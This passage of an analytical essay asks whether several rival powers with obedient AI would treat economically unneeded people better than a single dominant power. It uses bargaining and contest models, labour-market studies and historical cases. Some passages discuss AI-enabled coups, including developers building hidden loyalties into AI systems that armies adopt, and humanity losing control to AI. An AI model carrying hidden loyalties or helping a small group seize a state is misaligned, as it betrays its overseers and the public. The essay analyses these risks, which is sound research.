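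Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion about wages. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker is then worth the computing she saves, so nobody would pay an electrician more than the cost of the computing needed to do her work. But her wage would not fall to zero, because computing is scarce and has other uses. Wages would stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income would approach zero.

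Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, and in a competitive economy they would do so if it were worth more than their earnings outside the zone. But "before AI" in this proof means that computers do no work at all. Computers already make many workers more productive, so total wages could still fall below today's level. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose what they gained in between. The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the AI economy competes for the same scarce inputs.

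Even if wages hold up, people lose much of their bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today. Once machines can do all the essential work, a strike of the same size would barely slow it.

### Soldiers, police and officials

Even a rich ruler needs people to enforce his decisions. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup failed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the need for human forces protects the population in two ways. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that badly mistreats their families risks a coup, or may have nobody to defend it against one. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated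 surveillance would weaken both protections.

Officials have a similar influence. A tax inspector may give a struggling shop more time, and a judge may read a harsh law narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if they stay under control, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object to orders on principle. A well-meaning government would want most of this too, for the sake of honest and fast administration. But a civil service that never disobeys will also carry out orders that people would have resisted. The more reliably AI does what its controllers want, the more completely it removes this check. Controllers could build AI that refuses illegal orders, but they would have to choose to limit their own power.

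Kulveit and colleagues give three main reasons for states to replace people in these roles: machines are cheaper, they are easier to control, and other states may gain an advantage by using them first. Only the last depends on having rivals. A singleton could keep human soldiers and judges and accept some loss of efficiency, while a state with strong rivals might not dare to. Rivalry could therefore make people lose their usefulness faster. But a ruler without rivals who feared his own army would still have a strong reason to automate it.

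Kulveit and colleagues note that if the state taxed the machines and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* relies mostly on argument and historical analogy. The evidence it draws from Tilly and from oil states is uncertain, which makes its conclusions uncertain as well. It also covers cases in which humanity loses control to AI systems, which the assumption of narrowly aligned AI rules out.

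### How much bargaining can secure

These arguments imply that people's position weakens as others need them less, but don't establish how far it can weaken before people are worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni's model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives an answer. The paper is mainly about bargaining between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it. In that case, the controllers bargain with everyone else.

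The two sides divide one unit of resources. Everyone outside the controlling group receives a share *x*, and their well-being is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*).

Here *s* measures how productive resources are in people's hands, compared with 1 before AI. Each extra bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources, so *x* and *s* were both 1 and their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Let *x*ₕ be the share that leaves them exactly as well off as that. Then

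1 − e^(−*sx*ₕ) = 1 − e^(−1),

which means that *sx*ₕ = 1, and therefore *x*ₕ = 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, *s* is 10 and people need only 10 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before.

The controllers produce with the resources they keep. Their independence, *θ* (theta), is the fraction of their productivity that would remain if people stopped contributing. At *θ* = 0 they can produce nothing without people, and at *θ* = 1 they lose nothing. Write *κ* (kappa) for what the AI can produce from one unit of resources with people's full cooperation. Controllers who keep everything and do without people produce *κθ*. Controllers who pay people a share *x*, enough to keep them working, produce *κ*(1 − *x*). If they care only about their own output, they gain from paying people only when

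1 − *x* > *θ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*.

The AI's capability, *κ*, appears on both sides and cancels out. So more capable AI weakens people in this part of the model only if it also makes the controllers less dependent on them.

People gain from the arrangement only if they receive more than 1/*s*, and the controllers will pay less than 1 − *θ*. Both can gain only if 1/*s* is smaller than 1 − *θ* and the payment also covers what people need to keep working. With *s* = 10, people's withdrawal would have to reduce the controllers' output by more than 10 per cent. The table shows the results for several values of *θ*.

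| Independence (*θ*) | Output lost if people withdraw | Most the controllers would pay | Value of that payment to people (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% of resources | 157 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 137 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% | 62 |
| 1.00 | nothing | nothing | 0 |

These are upper limits. If several powers bid for the same people, the payment might rise towards the limit but could not go above it. People would also refuse a payment worth less than what they could keep without an agreement.

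What people could keep without a deal is crucial, because controllers with strong bargaining power can leave people badly off even while depending on them heavily. Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining solution, in which each side gets at least what it would have if talks failed, and bargaining power determines how the rest is divided. That power includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. Suppose *s* is 10 and *θ* is only 0.2, so that the controllers would lose 80 per cent of their output without people. Suppose also that people would lose half of their former well-being if talks failed, perhaps because the controllers hold the land and the power stations. Controllers who can make a final offer need only match the remaining half, which takes 3.8 per cent of the resources. People would then be half as well off as before AI, although the controllers would have given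 up almost 80 per cent of the resources if necessary. Russian serfs were in a similar position.

In Mohseni's computer tests, bargaining power often decided the outcome. Of 16,384 combinations of parameters, 62.3 per cent allowed an exchange that would leave both sides better off, but only 36.8 per cent led to one. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

The model so far treats people as one party that always bargains together. Suppose that several identical groups of technicians could each keep the data centres running. If one group asks for good pay, another can offer to do the job for less, and they undercut each other until the winner gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the controllers depend on the work. Suppliers have leverage only if they manage to act together or if they provide something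 the controllers cannot get elsewhere, such as a vital machine that only one factory makes.

Mohseni also computed an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what AI depends on. With *s* = 10, this group stays better off than before AI until *θ* reaches 0.92, even if the other side cares nothing about it. The rest of the population comes to depend on the other side's care much earlier. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the small group's bargaining power and cost of conflict, they too would need no care when *θ* is 0.5. Organisation could therefore help people for a while, though it could not raise the limit of 1 − *θ*.

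The outlook also depends heavily on *s*. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1 per cent of those resources, and exchange could in principle protect people until *θ* reached 0.99. Mohseni replies that growth reduces the share of resources needed to support people but gives controllers who don't care about them no reason to do so once *θ* reaches 1. People also need some land, food and energy however good technology becomes.

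Controllers who can do without people might leave them alone. Everyone else could then go on farming, building and trading with one another, and in the model they would be as well off as before. Mohseni accepts this, but only for controllers who do not want the resources that people live on. Restrepo's zone without AI has the same weakness, because it fails if AI companies can outbid its residents for land and power. Whether people end up worse off therefore depends partly on how many resources the controllers want, and controllers preparing for war with one another might want many.

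Mohseni assumes that independence rises as AI improves and does not derive this from the model. Several familiar objections dispute exactly that.

### Could people stay useful?

One objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because her time is worth more spent on law. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could similarly keep well-paid jobs, because the supply of AI will always be limited and AI will be worth more in other uses. He allowed for an exception if energy can be turned into computing, since it might then be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

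The principle is sound but does not protect people by itself. In Restrepo's model, it explains why wages stay above zero, but machines take over all the work that growth depends on. In Mohseni's model, it implies that people add something, so *θ* is below 1. With *s* = 10, people who added 3 per cent to the controllers' output would still have jobs, but exchange could not make them as well off as they were before AI.

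Another objection is that technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can do each part can do the new job as soon as it appears. This reply works only if the difficulty of human tasks has a limit. Korinek and Suh think the brain's finite capacity suggests that it does, but they also model the case without a limit, in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough.

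People may also prefer that other people do some kinds of work. Korinek and Suh found that if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo expects performers and hotel staff to keep working, but doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if a far better artificial one were available. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well want human teachers, but that this does not give anyone in power a reason to pay for schools.

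People can also earn good wages without having leverage over those in power. A popular singer may earn a good living, but a government loses no military or economic strength if she stops singing. Human judges and army officers have more leverage because they can refuse to cooperate. A society that wanted to preserve people's leverage would gain more by reserving those jobs for people than by reserving jobs in hotels and theatres.

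### Votes, revolt and repression

The right to vote does not depend on being useful. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If AI obeys an elected government, and the government obeys the election result, then people without strategic value can still decide how to use what machines produce.

A government that wants to ignore an election result now needs officials to falsify the count, police to clear the streets and soldiers to back them up, and any of these may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but lose much of their effect, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that few people can understand. This seems plausible but far from certain. Votes could keep their force for a long time in a country where nobody in charge tries to ignore them, but stopping someone who did try would be much harder than it is now.

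Revolt is the other form of leverage that does not depend on work. Mohseni's model represents it as the share of the controllers' output that people could destroy. Once *θ* reaches 1, revolt is the only leverage left. With *s* = 10, people would then have to be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of output to secure their former standard of living. Data centres and power lines are fixed targets, so people may be able to do this for a time. But the same damage becomes a smaller share as output grows. The controllers would also be better off without people who could only threaten them, which gives them a reason to disarm the population.

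There is some evidence that AI already makes unrest easier to suppress. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition technology with records of protests and other unrest. Unrest in an area led its government to buy more of the technology. The purchases also seemed to work, since weather that makes protests more likely produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers, so the demand for control helped advance the technology.

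The study covers one country with a large police force. Officers there use facial recognition to find out whom to look for, but they still make the arrests. The study therefore supports the claim that AI reduces the leverage people get from protest, but does not show that a government could do without human police. Drago and Laine go further, expecting advanced surveillance to detect almost every serious threat and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. No government has yet tested whether that would work against a determined population.

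### How much dependence remains in 2026

Nobody has measured *θ* for any state or company, but a few figures give an idea of how much those in charge still need people. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he puts a single human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. By these figures, eight billion brains have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all those computers. This is a crude comparison of raw capacity, and computing has grown quickly since 2023.

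Employment studies published in 2025 found early effects on some workers and little change overall. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots were already common in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark but had made no measurable difference to earnings or working hours by 2024.

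Armies still need people too. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, yet in 2024 Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers. Drones need operators and mechanics, and soldiers still have to hold territory.

Everything beyond this is projection. Korinek and Suh took their periods of five and 20 years from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In their five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years, or around the middle of 2026 if counted from Hinton's estimate. No such collapse has happened, which is evidence against the five-year timetable. It is much weaker evidence against the 20-year timetable, because in their model wages can keep rising until machines can do most of the work.

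## Why several powers might treat people better than one

If AI ends governments' dependence on people, rival powers need some other reason to treat people better than a single power would. The 2017 objection doesn't include one, but its defenders could give five. First, several rulers are less likely to all be bad than one ruler is to be bad. Second, people can leave a bad power for a better one. Third, powers may bid against each other for people. Fourth, rivals can deter or punish abuse. Fifth, a bad order is easier to replace when others exist alongside it.

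### Many rulers instead of one

The averaging argument appears in *The Polarity Problem* (2023), a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They suppose that every new superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will advocate for humanity, which should improve people's chances of survival. They add that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, so people might do the same even if most powerful AI systems did not share their values.

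This thought experiment concerns AI systems with goals of their own. But narrowly aligned AI pursues its controllers' goals, so the rulers' values are the ones that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten possible rulers would look after people they don't need.

Adding rulers does not by itself improve any one person's odds of decent treatment. Under a single ruler, everyone has the same 10 per cent chance and shares the same fate. If there are a hundred rulers and ten are decent, any given person still has a 10 per cent chance of living under a decent one, but some people almost certainly live well. That matters a great deal to someone who mainly fears extinction, but much less to someone who wants to know how her own government will treat her.

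Her odds do improve if a decent ruler will help people from other territories, for instance by letting them in. The chance that at least one of *n* independently chosen rulers is decent is

1 − 0.9^*n*.

If each ruler independently has a 10 per cent chance of being decent, the chance that at least one is decent is 10 per cent with one ruler, 41 per cent with five, 65 per cent with ten and over 99 per cent with fifty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on there being many powers, since with five there is still a 59 per cent chance that no ruler is decent.

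Rulers may also resemble one another. If they all reached the top through the same ruthless contest, ten of them tell us little more than one. The average of *n* rulers whose values have a correlation of *ρ* (rho) varies as much as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent rulers. Ten rulers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two.

Mohseni identifies a further problem that arises even if all the powers care about people to some degree. Each is glad to see people looked after, whoever does it, so each would rather another paid. In equilibrium, a power gives only if every power that cares more has already given everything it has. Ten mildly kind rulers might therefore leave the whole expense to the kindest, while a singleton's ruler would have nobody to leave it to. Governments that argue over who should take in refugees behave somewhat like this. The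 problem is smaller if each ruler cares mainly about his own population, since other rulers' giving would then not replace his.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main reservation is about war. If AI systems fought each other for a long time without a winner, people could become civilian casualties, and a single gamble on one system might be safer. They still tentatively judge that several systems would be better for humanity, and they invite readers who disagree to reverse their recommendations.

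### Moving to a better power

If people can move freely, how well they live depends on the best power that will admit them. This is the strongest protection that several powers could offer, but it requires one government to let people leave and another to admit them. As people become less useful, their own government becomes more willing to let them leave, but other governments become less willing to admit them.

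East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing workers it needed. About 2.7 million people had left since 1949, many of them young and skilled. A government that does not need its people has less reason to stop them from leaving, and may be pleased to see them go. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat for Florida, and sent some prisoners and psychiatric patients with them.

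Getting into another country has often been harder than leaving one. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria. The Nazi government was still driving Jews out and taking their property as they left. Most delegates expressed sympathy, but only the Dominican Republic offered to accept a large number. Although the world had dozens of independent states, many refugees could find none that would take them.

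Other refugees have fared much better. Around 200,000 Hungarians fled after Soviet troops crushed their uprising in 1956, and more than thirty countries soon resettled most of them. Western governments acted partly out of sympathy and partly because people fleeing communism embarrassed the Soviet Union, their Cold War rival. The refugees were therefore useful to these governments regardless of their skills. But a government that gains prestige from admitting a rival's victims may lose interest once the rivalry ends.

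AI would give countries reasons both to admit newcomers and to keep them out. If machines did the work, nobody could object that newcomers take jobs, and a rich power could house and feed them cheaply. But if a country paid each citizen a share of what its machines produced, every new citizen would reduce everyone else's share. The Gulf monarchies already have this problem, which may help explain why they so rarely grant citizenship to foreigners.

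Emigration helps the people who stay only if their ruler minds losing those who leave. If he does not need them, emigration may even make him more secure by removing the people most likely to organise against him.

### Competition for people

Several powers might also compete to attract people. A worker with two possible employers can usually get a better wage than a worker with one, and a population that several powers want could similarly get better treatment.

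Mohseni calculates how much people could gain from this competition. Powers that want the same population's cooperation raise their offers until they would do no better by winning it than by going without it. At that point, people receive a share of 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is the fraction of the controllers' productivity that would remain without people. This is the same upper limit as before.

People then receive the whole value of their cooperation. In the earlier example, with *s* = 10 and *θ* = 0.2, a single buyer who could make a final offer needed to pay only 3.8 per cent of the resources, which left people half as well off as before AI. If the only change were that several buyers bid against each other, they would pay 80 per cent and leave people nearly 1.6 times as well off as before AI.

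The difference shrinks as people become less useful. When *θ* is 0.95, rival bidders would leave people with 62 per cent of their former well-being instead of 50, and when *θ* is 1, nobody bids. Competition only raises the price of something that powers already want. Mohseni also notes that AI systems run by one developer might bargain as a single party, which would leave fewer competitors than there are systems. Even with several bidders, people would have to bargain together to get the higher price.

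Powers may want people's approval as well as their work. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in newly independent countries, and reports of racial segregation hurt the American side. In 1952, in the case that ended legal segregation in public schools, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination gave communists material for propaganda. The historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that concern about foreign opinion helped push the federal government towards reform.

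This is better evidence for the benefits of rivalry than the mass armies of the world wars, because it does not depend on how much Black Americans added to military strength. But foreign opinion mattered to American officials partly because other countries had votes at the United Nations, raw materials and sites for military bases. Rivals with advanced AI would still want land and minerals, but it is much less certain that they would still care what the people living there thought of them.

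### Rivals as a restraint

Powers can restrain one another if rivals object to how a power behaves and can punish it, even if none of them has any interest in people's work or good opinion. The four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons are a partial test of how a power behaves when no rival can match its strongest weapon.

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and has used none in war since. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949. In the meantime, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and a few months later the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States could have threatened nuclear attack to reverse either, but instead it supplied Berlin by air.

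This record counts against the view that only an equally armed rival can restrain a power. But the United States was far from a singleton. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also had to win elections, and after 1945 voters wanted their soldiers home. Narrowly aligned AI could remove that last kind of restraint, since a government with machine soldiers would not face pressure to bring troops home.

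Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a leader could eliminate its rivals before they were able to defend themselves. Let *A* be the time the leader needs to prepare a decisive attack, *D* the time a rival needs to prepare its defence, and *L* how far the rival lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, so a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence 3, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. Rivals therefore restrain each other most reliably when the lag between them is short and attacks take a long time to prepare.

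Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader attacks as soon as it can, because they are modelling power-seeking AI. The United States did not do this in the 1940s, which is a reason not to assume that every human government would. When applied to states, the inequality shows whether a leader could end a multipolar world, but not whether it would want to.

Even if the powers restrain one another, they may do nothing for each other's populations. Deterrence makes it dangerous to attack a power for any reason, including to stop it killing its own people or those it controls. When Soviet tanks entered Budapest in 1956, the United States sent no troops, largely because intervening risked war with a nuclear-armed rival.

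Armed intervention has occasionally ended mass killing. India went to war with Pakistan in 1971 and ended the Pakistani army's atrocities in what became Bangladesh. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Tanzania drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. But each country had its own reasons for going to war. Some ten million refugees had crossed into India, the Khmer Rouge had raided Vietnamese villages, and Amin's army had invaded Tanzania. Rivalry also worked against the victims in Cambodia. China attacked Vietnam within weeks of the overthrow, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations with Chinese and American support.

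Governments often do nothing if they have no such stake. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, the Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. Outsiders could have achieved more. *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (Krain, 2005) studied state-sponsored mass killings between 1955 and 1997 and found that interventions against the perpetrators reduced the killing, while impartial ones did not.

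None of the governments that India, Vietnam and Tanzania fought had nuclear weapons. A world in which every power controls advanced AI would probably resemble Budapest more than Cambodia, so outside intervention seems the weakest of the five protections. It could still help people under weak governments or outside any power's territory.

### Replacing a bad order

Under several powers, a failed way of providing for people affects only some people, and the other powers can see that it has failed. If one country gives everyone a cash income and another provides housing and food directly, both can learn which works better, so neither has to get it right the first time. A single power could also run experiments in different regions, but its rulers would decide which to allow and whether to act on the results.

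Allison Duettmann develops this argument in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) by listing several dangers of centralised control. It could make one set of values permanent, stop improving because nothing forces it to, and attract ruthless people to the single post at the top. A single organisation would also have fewer outsiders testing its AI for deception, and its rivals might strike first to prevent it from taking over. She acknowledges that having several powers is also dangerous, including through the spread of biological and cyber weapons. She concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get.

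Duettmann also claims that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide, but offers no evidence. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the claim can only be about concentrated power inside states or regional empires. Germany murdered six million Jews even though several other great powers existed and it was at war with most of them.

Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) offers a better historical case. Mokyr argues that Europe's division into many states prevented any one ruler from suppressing new ideas everywhere, because writers could move or publish abroad. René Descartes, for example, wrote most of his major works in the Dutch Republic. The benefits to ordinary people came largely through science and industry and took centuries to arrive, during which European states were often at war. But the mechanism depends on writers and ideas being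 able to cross borders, not on anyone needing ordinary people's labour.

Seeing a better country does not always make people demand change. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those who lived where the signal did not reach. Those who could watch it were more satisfied with life under the communist government, apparently because they watched mostly for entertainment. North Korea has also survived since 1948 beside a South Korea that became far richer and freer.

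Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention removed 16. If AI replaced the generals who might turn on a leader and the police who might refuse to shoot at crowds, coups and uprisings would be unlikely to succeed, however many powers there were. Having several powers would still allow foreign intervention, which accounts for about 5 per cent of these cases, and whatever influence foreign examples and money have on the rest. That is much less than the argument for correction suggests, but more than a secure singleton would offer.

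Commenters on Gentzel's post disagreed about how much freedom a singleton would allow while it lasted. One thought that a ruler determined to stay supreme would have to forbid anything that might produce a challenger, whereas citizens of rival countries have their own reason not to cause too much trouble, because a country they like might lose to another. This commenter saw a dilemma between several powers, where people are free but coordination is difficult, and a singleton, where they might be well fed and safe but miserable and powerless.

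The reply in the thread was that people need some options, but not every option, to be happy, and that the United States is very powerful and still gives its citizens a great deal of freedom. It showed less respect for other countries' autonomy during the Cold War, when it saw communism as a threat to its existence. By that reasoning, a singleton that felt safe could be tolerant. But it might feel safe only because it watched everyone closely, and its subjects could not leave if it stopped being tolerant.

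### One Western AI project or several

The same arguments come up on a smaller scale in a debate about whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects. A merged project would not be a singleton as long as China had its own, but it would leave far fewer independent developers.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, though it describes the question as very unclear. Competing projects employ people with the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell good AI to many customers at low prices, which gives everyone else more capable tools. A single project would probably also work more closely with the American government, because a president can give more attention to one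 project than to five.

A single project could have safeguards, such as letting private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and laws barring it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought objects that the project would follow these rules as a matter of policy, whereas competing firms must sell widely to survive. The project could abandon its policy more easily than the firms could stop selling. But competition for customers protects only people who can pay. If wages collapse and no other income replaces them, firms will have as little reason to compete for ordinary customers as for ordinary workers.

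Merging would make Western developers race each other less, but China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the merged project's models. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. Good versions of both depend on the American government doing its job well, so a government that would mismanage one project might also fail to regulate five.

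Several powers could control AI built by a single developer. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea that governments should build AGI together. Many states would then have a claim on a single set of machines, and people's safety would depend on how those states shared control.

### Several tyrannies

The same changes that make people less useful may also make it harder to share control within each state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take over a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

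Having several developers helps guard against hidden loyalties in AI systems, because rival experts might discover them. It also helps prevent one group from keeping capabilities to itself, which would not be easy if others had systems nearly as good. It does much less to stop a president from automating his own army, since even in a world of ten powers, the president of any one of them could do so. The defences against that are domestic, such as courts, legislatures and armed forces whose AI refuses unlawful orders.

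Several powers could therefore mean several dictatorships. Averaging across their rulers would then mean averaging across the kind of people who stage coups. Emigrants could move only to other dictatorships, and a ruler who mistreats his own population has little reason to punish another for doing the same.

Rival rulers have also helped each other against their subjects. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria, another great power, crush a revolution in Hungary. He gained little territory or money. He intervened because he feared that a successful revolution next door might inspire one in his own lands.

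In the mid-1970s the security services of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay began to hunt one another's exiles under an arrangement called Operation Condor. Argentina and Chile were rivals who nearly went to war over a few islands in 1978, yet a Chilean who had fled to Buenos Aires was still in danger there. Many exiles survived because countries outside the arrangement took them in. If all the powers in the world made such an agreement, no country would be left to take exiles in.

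## How competition reduces what is left for people

Even if rival powers never go to war, they still spend money on weapons, spies and military research that they could have spent on supporting people. The reply to the case for several powers relies on this cost, because a singleton would avoid most of it. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* predicts that competition will leave "far less potential surplus value for other humans" but doesn't estimate how much less.

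### Values that depend on having something to spare

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson described the present as a brief period when wealth protects people from the consequences of beliefs and values that do not help them survive. Incomes have risen because output has grown faster than population, and he thought this could not last. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, would eventually grow faster than the economy and push incomes down to near subsistence, "unless strong central controls prevent it". Hanson expected our descendants living on these incomes to be basically happy. A commenter replied that whoever is in charge would restrict births where they caused problems.

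Bostrom was more pessimistic in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a population in which some beings enjoy humour, games and friendship while others do nothing but work and multiply. If the pastimes bring no advantage, the beings that give them up gradually take over. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, by changing the rules so that giving up everything enjoyable no longer gave an advantage.

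That process takes many generations, but rivalry can strain a government's budget within a year. Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gave arms races as an example of "multipolar traps". *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, defines these as situations where each individual's best course makes the group worse off. Countries would rather spend their defence budgets on schools or hospitals, but one that did so might lose a war to a neighbour that did not. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for a system that nobody controls, even though everyone in it hates it.

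Alexander listed four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value. Some competitors have resources to spare. Exploitation has physical limits, since a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can sometimes coordinate to stop competing. If machines do the work, nobody has to keep workers fit, and powers that sell little to ordinary people have less reason to please them. People without strategic value would then depend mainly on spare resources and coordination.

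*Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* considers powers that can become more competitive only by giving up something they value. It includes the objection that this trade-off doesn't force them to become more competitive, since they could equally give up competitiveness for more of what they value. An economic model of contests explains what would push them towards competitiveness, and how far.

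### A contest between equal powers

Five companies that lobby for the same licence all pay for their campaigns, but only one gets the licence. Gordon Tullock (1980) analysed contests of this kind in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, and economists have since applied his model to arms races.

Suppose that *n* equal powers compete for a prize worth *V*, such as everything their machines could produce with the world's land, energy and minerals. One power spends *x*, and each of its *n* − 1 rivals spends *y*. Its chance of winning is

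*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + (*n* − 1)*y*^*r*).

If the powers divide the prize, the same formula can represent the power's share. The exponent *r* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. A power that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 52 per cent of the time if *r* is 0.1, 59 per cent if it is 0.5, 67 per cent if it is 1 and 80 per cent if it is 2.

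The power's expected gain is *V* times its chance of winning, minus *x*. It keeps increasing *x* until one more unit of spending raises the expected prize by exactly one unit. Differentiating the expected gain with respect to *x*, and then setting *x* equal to *y* because equal powers end up spending the same, gives

*r*(*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*x*) = 1, so *x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*².

All *n* powers together therefore spend

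*r*(*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*.

With two powers, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, each spends 25. If one raised its spending to 26, it would spend 1 more but its expected prize would rise by only 0.98. If it cut its spending to 24, it would save 1 but its expected prize would fall by 1.02. Neither has a reason to change, although each would still have an even chance of winning if both spent only 5.

The formula holds only while *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that limit, each power would have to spend more than the *V*/*n* it wins on average, so it would do better to drop out.

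| Number of powers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | Spending reaches 100% of *V* at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 50% | *r* = 2 |
| 5 | 8% | 40% | 80% | *r* = 1.25 |

Decisiveness affects total spending more than the number of rivals does. Moving from two powers to five raises spending by 60 per cent, while raising *r* from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by ten. Adding more powers beyond five adds little to spending. With *r* = 0.5, fifty powers would spend 49 per cent of the prize, compared with 40 per cent for five. This helps Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's averaging argument, which works best with many powers.

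Unequal rivals also spend less than equal ones. Suppose *r* is 1 and there are two powers, but one gets nine times as much strength from each unit it spends. The weaker power has little hope of winning, so it spends less, which lets the stronger one spend less too. Together they spend 18 per cent of the prize instead of 50. A world with one dominant power and a few weak rivals might therefore keep much of the surplus that a singleton would have.

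The figure of zero for a single power leaves out the cost of controlling its own population. In 2011, China budgeted more for public security than for its armed forces. A single power that feared its people might also spend heavily on watching them, although AI would make this cheaper.

Some critics think Alexander's picture depends on people being completely selfish. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. In the contest model, if each power valued a rival's victory at 5 per cent of its own, the difference between winning and losing would shrink by only a twentieth, and so would total spending. But a little kindness matters much more when the powers decide what to do with the part of the prize they haven't spent. Five powers with *r* = 0.5 would have about 60 per cent of the prize left, and if they gave away 5 per cent of that, it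 would come to 3 per cent of the whole prize.

### What AI could do to decisiveness

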